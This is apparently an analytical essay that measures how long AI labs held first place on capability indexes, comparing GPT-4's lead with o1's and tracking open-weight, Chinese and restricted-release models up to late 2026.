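The table counts days from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and from the arrival of o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December. It includes only models that each tester scored.

| Measure | First rival above o1-preview | First rival above o1 | R1's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | R1, 130 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 110 days | Between the two |
| METR, 50% horizon | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 81 days | Between the two |
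| SimpleBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before o1's release | Below both |

The best-supported conclusion is that a rival took about four months to release a model better overall than o1-preview. This figure depends on the ECI's central estimates, and the time for a particular kind of work ranges from six weeks to five and a half months. The claim that "DeepSeek matched o1 in four months" is fair for contest problems but not in general, because R1 is below o1 on all three measures.

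On the ECI, the full o1 also lost its lead after just under four months, but to Google. Google ended OpenAI's lead as a company after 194 days.

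## The same measurement applied to GPT-4

Rivals took 352 days to pass GPT-4 and 130 days to pass o1-preview, so the usual comparison of a year to four months is roughly right. By other fair comparisons, GPT-4's lead lasted 1.8 to five times as long as o1-preview's. GPT-4 was a bigger step than o1-preview, and its rivals started from further behind.

### The models that caught up with GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, no other company's language model came close to it on the tests then in use. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 70.7% for the best rival tested in the same way. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 placed in the top tenth of candidates, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, placed in the bottom tenth.

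The table lists each company's own scores. HumanEval contains 164 short Python exercises, and GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Date | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival on each test before GPT-4 | – | 70.7% | 26.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 86.4% | 67.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 (announced) | 90.0% or 83.7% | 74.4% | 94.4% (with a vote) |
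| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 86.8% | 84.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 96.8% |

Google announced Gemini Ultra 267 days after GPT-4's release, with a headline MMLU score of 90.0%. Google sampled 32 answers to each question, whereas OpenAI had taken one answer after showing GPT-4 five example questions. Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points lower than GPT-4 under OpenAI's conditions (83.7% against 86.4%) and 2.7 points higher under Google's (90.0% against 87.3%).

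The public could not use Gemini Ultra until 8 February 2024, when Google put it in a paid version of its chatbot. If Gemini Ultra counts as a match, GPT-4's lead lasted 267 days, counting to Gemini's announcement, or 331 days, counting to Ultra's public release. Epoch AI's table has no score for Gemini Ultra, and few people at the time thought it had clearly matched GPT-4. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) described Google's presentation of Gemini as "mostly underwhelming".

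Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is a better candidate for the model that ended GPT-4's lead. Anthropic announced it on 4 March 2024, 356 days after GPT-4, but Epoch AI uses the date in the model's version name, 29 February, which gives 352 days. Its 0.4-point lead over GPT-4 on MMLU could be chance, but its 18-point lead on HumanEval is too large for that. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* lists 47% and its *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists 36%.

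On METR's software tasks, however, Claude 3 Opus still trailed GPT-4, with a time horizon of just under four minutes compared with five minutes and 22 seconds. R1 later showed the same pattern against o1.

Many people dated the end of GPT-4's lead by Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. Claude 3 Opus took first place in late March 2024 with 1,253 points to GPT-4's 1,251, according to MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. A model with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3% of the time. Willison (2024) still took the change in first place as a turning point, writing of GPT-4 that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

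The GPT-4 in second place was an updated version, though. By then the original GPT-4 was about level with Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest new model, and behind the mid-sized Sonnet. Google's Bard chatbot, helped by web search, had also overtaken the original in January. The Arena ranking therefore gives a slightly shorter lag for the March 2023 model and a slightly longer one for OpenAI's best model. Anthropic held first place only briefly. A newer GPT-4 had retaken it by 12 April, although The Decoder noted that Claude 3 Opus still led on prompts of more than 500 tokens.

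Open-weight and Chinese developers took longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to score above GPT-4 on the ECI, after 497 days. Baidu, the Chinese search company, claimed in October 2023 that its Ernie 4.0 was as good as GPT-4, but Epoch AI has no score for it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the first Chinese model above GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024, 555 days after GPT-4 and a week after o1-preview.

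In the same data, the first DeepSeek model to score above GPT-4 is V3, released on 26 December 2024, 653 days after GPT-4. An earlier version, V2.5, has no score but may have passed GPT-4 in September. On these figures, DeepSeek passed GPT-4 only 25 days before it passed o1-preview.

### The months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in the summer of 2022, at least six months before releasing it. In a launch statement that Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning it trained GPT-4 further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Those six months alone were longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

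Some people also used GPT-4 before its official release, because Microsoft put an early version into its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The lead over Claude 3 Opus grows to 387 days if counted from that preview, and to at least 18 months if counted from the end of GPT-4's main training run.

OpenAI's private head start with o1 was about 14 months, by Pachocki's account, but adding each model's private head start to its public lag would not give a fair comparison. GPT-4's head start is counted from the summer of 2022, when OpenAI had a full-sized model that needed more work, whereas o1's is counted from an early research result. OpenAI hasn't said when it finished training o1-preview, and Anthropic hasn't said how long it held Claude 3 Opus before release. Only the public dates are available for both leads.

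### How certain the 352 days are

Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 ECI points in the September 2026 data (126.5 versus 126.2). The 90% intervals are 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus and 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, so the difference is far too small to show which model was better. By comparison, R1's margin over o1-preview was about four points.

If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point less, the first rival to score above GPT-4 would have been the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 427 days after GPT-4's release. But OpenAI had released better versions of GPT-4 by then, so its lead as a company would have lasted until Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived on 20 June 2024, 464 days after GPT-4.

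The strictest matching rule, under which a rival must be significantly better, also points to about 464 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 130 by definition, and the top of GPT-4's interval is 130.06. GPT-4 therefore scored higher in slightly more than 5% of the redraws, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the edge of significance. The lenient rule gives an implausibly short lead of 64 days, because it counts Google's PaLM 2 as a match. PaLM 2's central estimate is 11 points lower than GPT-4's, but its interval is so wide that the two overlap.

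In a later edition of the index, GPT-4 scores 122 and Claude 3 Opus scores 126, which makes the end of the lead clearer. But GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's own successor to GPT-4, scores 125. Epoch AI dates this model to 25 January 2024, so GPT-4 itself would have led for 317 days, or only 237 if the score belongs to the version that OpenAI released in November 2023, as the model's name in the September table suggests. OpenAI's lead as a company is still 352 days, since Claude 3 Opus also scores above GPT-4 Turbo.

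### The ratios between the two leads

The counts below use ECI scores and Epoch AI's dates, except that they date Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025.

| What the count measures | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Ratio | Full o1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days until any rival passed it | 352 | 130 | 2.7 | 98 | 3.6 |
| Days until an open-weight model passed it | 497 | 130 | 3.8 | 220 | 2.3 |
| Days until a Chinese model passed it | 555 | 130 | 4.3 | 220 | 2.5 |
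| Days until a DeepSeek model passed it | 653 | 130 | 5.0 | 286 | 2.3 |

OpenAI as a company led for 352 days with GPT-4, 1.8 times as long as the 194 days it led with o1-mini and o1 together. This ratio best measures how much OpenAI's advantage over its competitors had shrunk. If its GPT-4 lead lasted until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ratio is 2.4.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4's 352 days at the top with the full o1's 98, a ratio of 3.6. That ratio correctly compares how long each model led, but it exaggerates the decline in OpenAI's advantage. It leaves out the 96 days that o1-mini spent at the top before o1, and GPT-4 had no such predecessor. The usual comparison of a one-year lead with a four-month lead corresponds to the ratio of 2.7.

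For open-weight and Chinese models, the result depends heavily on which version of o1 is compared with GPT-4. R1 passed o1-preview quickly, so both ratios are about four when that version is used. They fall to about 2.5 with the full o1, which neither group passed until Alibaba did in July 2025. Open-weight developers were therefore catching up faster than in 2023, but the improvement was about fourfold only against o1-preview, the weaker of the two versions.

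No single benchmark can replace the index in these comparisons. By late 2024, MMLU and GSM8K were too easy to distinguish the best models, while AIME was too hard for GPT-4. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 in 2025, it could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond or on its practice AIME problems, so it used later versions of GPT-4. The earliest version with a score on the practice AIME problems came out 13 months after the original.

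### Was o1 a smaller step?

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two readings of Epoch AI's count. GPT-4 may have been exceptional, or competition may have become fiercer since. The next table helps to separate these effects by showing, for each release, the gap in ECI points between the new leader and the best rival model then available.

| New leader | Best rival at the time | Gap in points | Days to close it | Points per year |
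|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | LLaMA-65B (109.7) | 16.5 | 352 | 17 |
| o1-preview (135.8) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 5.8 | 130 | 16 |
| o1 (142.7) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2) | 7.5 | 98 | 28 |

Rivals closed in on GPT-4 and o1-preview at almost the same speed. Taken at face value, the smaller gap between o1-preview and its rivals explains the whole difference between GPT-4's 352 days and o1-preview's 130.

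But the gap for GPT-4 is probably overstated. The index doesn't cover models from before 2023, and some of Google's were better than Meta's LLaMA-65B. On MMLU, a Google model tuned for such tests scored 75.2%, while LLaMA-65B scored 63%. If Google's best model in March 2023 was already as good as PaLM 2, which it released in May, the gap was 11.5 points. In that case, GPT-4's step was twice as large as o1-preview's, which accounts for most, but not all, of the ratio of 2.7.

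Rivals were also improving faster by the time they had to catch up with the full o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. At that pace, rivals would need about half as long to match an advance of a given size. This evidence is partly circular because the best score includes OpenAI's own reasoning models, and a leader can speed up without its rivals doing so.

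The step from GPT-4o to o1 was large in mathematics. OpenAI's AIME 2024 score rose by 65 points, much more than GPT-4's gain on MMLU, yet R1 matched o1's score in 130 days. A small step overall may explain why R1 came close on general ability, but it can't explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly in mathematics.

### Further training of an existing model

A company that wanted to match GPT-4 in 2023 had to train a new and much larger base model, but to match o1-preview it could take a good model it already had and train it to reason. DeepSeek made R1 this way from V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, so the extra training added about 6.6 points, slightly more than o1-preview's lead over its best rival at launch.

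The extra training also seems to have been cheap. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap", and cites Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that the work cost no more than about $10 million. These are informed guesses, since OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on o1 and Amodei's company competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

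This explanation has two problems. The first is that R1's 130 days leave out much of the work, because DeepSeek needed a strong base model first and did not have one as good as V3 until late 2024. The second, which Second Thoughts raises, is that if adding reasoning was easy, someone should have done it sooner. The low cost of the training explains only why rivals could copy o1 quickly.

### Rivals with better models and similar research

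By 12 September 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral all had a model with a higher ECI score than GPT-4. In March 2023, probably no rival had a model within ten points of GPT-4. Many more companies could therefore plausibly match OpenAI's next advance, and when several companies are trying to catch up, the first to succeed will usually do so sooner than a single company would.

The best evidence for this explanation is that leads became short before reasoning models existed. Claude 3 Opus led the ECI for 40 days, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o then led for 72 days between them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84. OpenAI led for 194 days with o1-mini and o1, more than twice as long as any of these, so its lead in reasoning models was long by the standards of 2024. But the earlier leaders were only about one point ahead of the models they replaced, and rivals can close such a small gap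 quickly even if they aren't improving faster than before.

Some rivals were also working on similar methods. DeepSeek published its technique of comparing several attempts at the same question in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Second Thoughts that DeepSeek's papers from that year show it was already pursuing reasoning through reinforcement learning. He also thought it "safe to assume" that almost every large lab had a model at o1's level internally. Google's early release of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gives his assumption some support, but nobody outside the labs could check it.

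A good base model was not enough to produce a reasoning model. Meta had passed GPT-4 in July 2024, five months before DeepSeek did on the ECI, but it had no reasoning model to offer when R1 came out. Second Thoughts cites a report in The Information that Meta set up several "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's work.

### A public demonstration that the method worked

Rivals may have moved quickly because o1 showed them which approach to pursue. Hendrycks argued in a post that OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting", because other teams then knew that reinforcement learning could make long reasoning work. He thought that details leaked in San Francisco conversations had also helped, for instance by letting other teams avoid search methods that had not worked. He thought a team that had the idea would need a few months to reproduce o1. Altman made a similar point in December 2024,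 writing that it is relatively easy "to copy something that you know works".

The timing is compatible with this account. Second Thoughts guesses that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI announced o1, and notes reports that Chinese regulators' checks can delay a release by one or two months. DeepSeek would then have done the main work in two or three months. But it put R1-Lite-Preview online 69 days after the o1 announcement, which would be remarkably fast for a team starting from nothing. Given DeepSeek's earlier research, it is more likely that o1 led the company to speed up a project, or put more computing power into it, than that o1 gave it the idea.

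GPT-4 was also a public demonstration. From March 2023 every competitor knew what a larger and better-trained language model could do, and they still took a year to match it. OpenAI was about equally secretive both times. It withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety, and it later hid o1's reasoning text. A demonstration alone therefore can't explain why the lag was shorter for o1. It probably mattered more for o1 because what it showed was cheap to reproduce, and the main obstacle had been uncertainty about whether it would work.

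### Training on o1's outputs

Rivals could also have trained their models on o1's output. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. People familiar with the matter said Microsoft's researchers had seen individuals possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. Second Thoughts relays these reports, along with a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained o1's hidden reasoning, but calls all of this unsubstantiated.

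The strongest evidence that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning is R1-Zero, which by DeepSeek's account learned from automatic grades on its own attempts. OpenAI's models could still have helped elsewhere, such as by producing some of the text used to train V3. But any such text more likely came from ordinary OpenAI models than from o1, which had been available for only a few months, and only to paying customers.

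More importantly, rivals could also train on GPT-4's outputs. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and showed its answers in full, whereas it hid the most useful part of o1's output. Training on a leader's answers did not close the gap in 2023. Vicuna's developers trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on users' ChatGPT conversations, and the resulting open model scores 93.9 on the ECI, below the original LLaMA's 99.9. Vicuna was a small project aimed at better conversation, so a well-funded company could have done much more. Still, copied outputs are the least convincing explanation for why rivals caught up with o1 faster than with GPT-4.

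### Which explanations would hold for another advance

Strong competition is the factor most likely to persist. In Epoch AI's data to August 2026, five other companies had a model within 6.5 points of the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next company to make a large advance will have several rivals close behind it, as OpenAI did in September 2024 but not in March 2023.

The effect of a public demonstration should also recur if the leader releases its model and rivals can tell roughly how it works. The effect would be weaker if the leader kept the model for internal use, or if the advance came from many small improvements that outsiders could not identify.

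Catching up may not be as cheap next time. Amodei expected the low cost to be temporary, because reasoning training was still at a small scale in early 2025 and would become expensive as companies scaled it up. An advance that needs a new base model, scarce chips or a long training run would be harder to copy, even for a company that fully understood it.

The next step could also be larger than o1-preview's. The best models have recently improved by 14 points a year. At that pace, rivals would need five months to gain 5.8 points and ten to 14 months to close a gap as large as the one GPT-4 opened. A lead of about a year is therefore still possible if one company makes a big enough jump.

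## How long leads lasted after o1

Since GPT-4, no company has held the lead for a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the longest lead since then was OpenAI's 216 days in 2025, and individual models have usually held first place for about seven weeks. It is less clear whether followers are catching up faster. On the ECI, open-weight models released since R1 have trailed by more than R1 did, but the gap has narrowed on two other measures.

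### The leaders by model and by company

In July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 models that had held first place on the index after GPT-4, each for less than 100 days. The table below uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date, which comes from Google.

| Model | Company | Reached first place | ECI | Days in first place | Company's unbroken lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
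| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 | 194 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 22 | 22 |
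| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 | 216 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 | |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 | 180 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 | |
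| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | At least 84 | At least 84 |

The median of the 16 completed tenures is 48 days, which agrees with the seven weeks in the July count. But when tenures are grouped by company, OpenAI held first place for 590 of the 635 days between the releases of o1-preview and Claude Fable 5. Google interrupted it twice, for about three weeks each time. OpenAI's three leads lasted 194, 216 and 180 days, with no clear trend.

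### Why tenures shrank but company leads did not

A company's lead equals the number of its models that held first place in turn, multiplied by their average tenure. For OpenAI's three leads, this gives

$$194 = 2 \times 97, \qquad 216 = 4 \times 54, \qquad 180 = 4 \times 45$$

OpenAI replaced its best model about twice as often during its second and third leads as during its first, but all three leads lasted about the same amount of time.

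Other counts of releases show the same acceleration. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three periods. The average time between major releases by the leading companies fell from 213 days in the first period to 120 in the second and 51 in the third, which began in 2025. A new leader every seven weeks fits this latest pace if almost every major release takes first place.

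Some of the replacements also scored only slightly higher than the model they replaced. o3-pro scored 0.5 points more than o3, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5, even though each is a version of the earlier model that uses more computing power per answer. Without them, o3 would have led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, both longer than o1 did.

Google's first interruption of OpenAI's lead was short partly because OpenAI already had a stronger model, o3, which it had announced 95 days before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models are dated by announcement instead of release, Google never led in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI's first two leads become a single lead of 432 days. This assumes that the version of o3 announced in December 2024 was at least as good as the released one, as its higher announced scores suggest.

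### How much depends on the edition of the index

The latest change of leader is the least certain. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point at its release, according to the news site ProPakistani. It was 0.3 points behind in the July data (161.0 against 161.3) and 0.8 points ahead in the September data (162.5 against 161.7). The order changed twice because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. The two models' 90% intervals in September overlap almost completely. Anyone using the July data would conclude that OpenAI's third lead had not ended.

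Earlier editions would have broken up OpenAI's leads in other places:

- In the October 2025 edition, Epoch AI lists the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.1 and o3 at 144.2. Google would have interrupted OpenAI's second lead after 50 days.
- In an edition whose newest models date from December 2025, Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. OpenAI would not have regained first place on 11 December.
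- In the edition of May 2026, Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9. Google would have led for 14 days from 19 February, splitting OpenAI's 180 days into leads of 70 and 96 days.

A stricter matching rule lengthens OpenAI's lead. Under this rule, a lead ends only when the 90% interval for a rival's model lies entirely above that of the leading company's best model. No rival met this condition between o1-preview's release and 1 September 2026, so OpenAI's lead would have lasted at least 719 days. The rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. But it shows that OpenAI's leads of about six months each come from counting every small difference as a change of leader.

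The order of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at any moment is therefore uncertain, but it is much more certain that OpenAI was at or near the top throughout the period.

### The leaders after June 2026

By 1 September Claude Fable 5 had led the ECI for 84 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 0.9 points behind it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.4 points behind. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had already taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, with 61 points to Fable 5's 60. Fable 5's lead on that index lasted 45 days. The choice of index doesn't affect Anthropic's lead as a company, because both models are Anthropic's.

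That lead ended within days of the ECI's last update, at least on the other index. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.1, the highest score it had measured. By 9 September, 92 days after the release of Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied that score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index in late October. On 3 December Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, on a related index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time.

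All three companies thus held or shared first place within three months. If the ECI shows the same pattern once it covers the autumn, leads measured by company will also have become shorter.

### How far behind open-weight models were

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months (six under the stricter rule) in early 2026.

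The two averages aren't enough to show that the lag grew. The more exact result for the first period is 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the average for the later period. The two studies also averaged the lag differently, the first over score levels and the second over calendar days.

The lag also varied widely, which an average doesn't show. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored a point lower. In the summer of 2024, the gap closed for about seven weeks because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. It reopened the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

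Raschka measures the lag of each major open-weight model by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. His scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. The next table shows his results beside the lags that the same rule gives on the September ECI data.

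| Open-weight model | Release | Days behind on the ECI | First closed model at that ECI level | Days behind according to Raschka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 33 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 34 | o1 | 130 |
| R1 (May update) | 28 May 2025 | 162 | o1 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 100 | o3 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 204 | o3 | – |
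| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 173 | GPT-5 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 210 | Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 133 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | – | – | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | – | – | 175 |

Raschka's index gives the usual figure of 130 days for R1, but it rates R1 lower relative to OpenAI's models than the ECI does. On the ECI, R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days, and the first closed model to score above R1 was the full o1, released only 34 days before R1. On Raschka's index, a closed model released on 12 September 2024 had already reached R1's score, so R1 had at best matched OpenAI's September models.

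Raschka's figures and the ECI also show different trends. Raschka's lags for the leading open-weight models fall from 130 days to 95 and then 64. On the ECI, R1 was unusually close to the best closed models, and every later open-weight model in the table was at least 100 days behind. But Kimi K3's lag is the shortest on the ECI since July 2025, and the September data can't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the ECI may yet show lags shrinking too.

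An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day of its release, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when Raschka published his comparison. Epoch AI's averages include this added time, so they should be longer than lags at release even if nothing else differs.

All these figures probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, because open-weight models do worse on private tests. Another reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

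### Chinese models and DeepSeek's own record

Every model that has held first place on the ECI since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, twice the 3.5 months for open-weight models over nearly the same years. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, made the best open-weight models for much of 2023 and 2024.

Since then, most of the leading open-weight models have been Chinese, so the two lags have become similar. Some Chinese models are closed, however, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was the best Chinese model on the ECI when it came out in May 2026. It was 159 days behind the first American model at its level, and Kimi K3 cut the lag to 133 days two months later. Both figures are shorter than the seven-month average.

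DeepSeek fell further behind after R1. By the same rule, its lag was 34 days for R1, 162 for the May update and 229 for V3.2 in December 2025. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was 260 days behind, and an August update reduced this to 189. A DeepSeek release had prompted the four-month claim, but the lag for each of these later models was longer than four months. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 came from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai instead.

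R1 was not typical. It came out soon after OpenAI had introduced a new method, and DeepSeek was unusually well prepared to copy it. Even DeepSeek did not repeat that result in the following 18 months.

Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the start of December 2026. Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and almost six months behind the best closed models.

### Does each benchmark belong to an era?

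Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure leads over several years. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time. Developers then improve their models on it until nearly all of them score close to the maximum, and the benchmark can no longer separate them. Comparing new models on old tests, or old models on new tests, will therefore hide real differences.

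Their alternative is to give each of the three periods its own tests:

1. For "early scaling", from 2022 to 2024, they used school arithmetic, short programs and factual questions.
2. For "reasoning", from 2024 to 2025, they used harder tests such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised questions.
3. For "agentic" models, since 2025, they used tests of long tasks in software engineering, web research and customer service.

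For each period, they expressed every model's result on each test as a percentage of the best result and averaged the tests with equal weight. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the period's first important closed model.

In the first period, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after developers got access to it. In the second, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview, and only its May 2025 update closed the gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The authors conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period.

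Benchmarks do become too easy, as AIME and MMLU clearly show, and Epoch AI's researchers observe that this happens within one to three years. But Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with this problem by linking old tests to new ones.

A single scale is still a poor guide for some buyers. OpenAI led the index for nearly all of 2025, but according to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic was making Claude the default tool for programming. A buyer who wanted a coding agent would therefore have named a different leader.

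The halving is much weaker evidence than the need for new tests. It rests on three periods, and the authors chose where each one begins. They start the third with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts saw it as the first reliable agent, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the authors' own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the third period started with GPT-5.2, the time to catch up would have fallen by about 30% from the second period, not by half.

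Matching the first model of a period is also easier than matching the best current one. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. Followers can match the first model of each new period faster and still be as far behind the newest models as before.

Kimi K3's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of tests. It scored above Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. Raschka puts it 95 days behind, and on the ECI it was 133 days behind and five points below Fable 5. The SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable 5 for its daily work, partly because of Anthropic's software and partly because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

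### Models that companies held back

All these counts rely on public releases, and some of the most capable models of 2026 were not public at first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. We can't use the ECI to measure how long Mythos Preview's lead lasted, because Epoch AI's July data file lists an early version of the model without a score.

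The best available substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly on 9 June. According to The Decoder, it has the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, a later restricted model. Mythos Preview may have been weaker than Fable 5, in which case rivals matched Mythos Preview sooner than the estimates below suggest.

The estimates depend on which of three starting dates and which of two rivals is used. In the July ECI data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Fable 5, so OpenAI had reached that level by 23 April. On the Artificial Analysis index, no rival scored higher than Fable 5 until GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 to Fable 5's 50 in the September version.

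| Start of the count | Days to GPT-5.5 Pro | Days to GPT-6 Astra (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026: assumed end of Mythos's training | 67 | 206 |
| 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 16 | 155 |
| 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Already matched | 92 |

The February date is an assumption by Cloutier and colleagues, not something Anthropic has confirmed.

Mathematics results favor the longer estimates. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the later model of that name. It also reports 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Because 100% is the maximum, OpenAI had caught up on this test within about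 five months of the April announcement, and perhaps much earlier.

Counting restricted-access models can also shift a lead from one company to another. If Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5 and the count includes it from April, OpenAI's third lead on the September data lasted 117 days instead of 180. But OpenAI may also have had better unreleased models at the time. A fair count has to include both companies' private models or neither's, and outsiders have reliable dates only for public models.

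Cloutier and colleagues considered whether longer safety testing could explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster. If a company holds a finished model for months, its rivals have those extra months to work before the lead is counted from the model's release. They reply that companies have long held models back. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, while the equivalent delay for Mythos would have been only 114 days, ending with the release of Fable 5.

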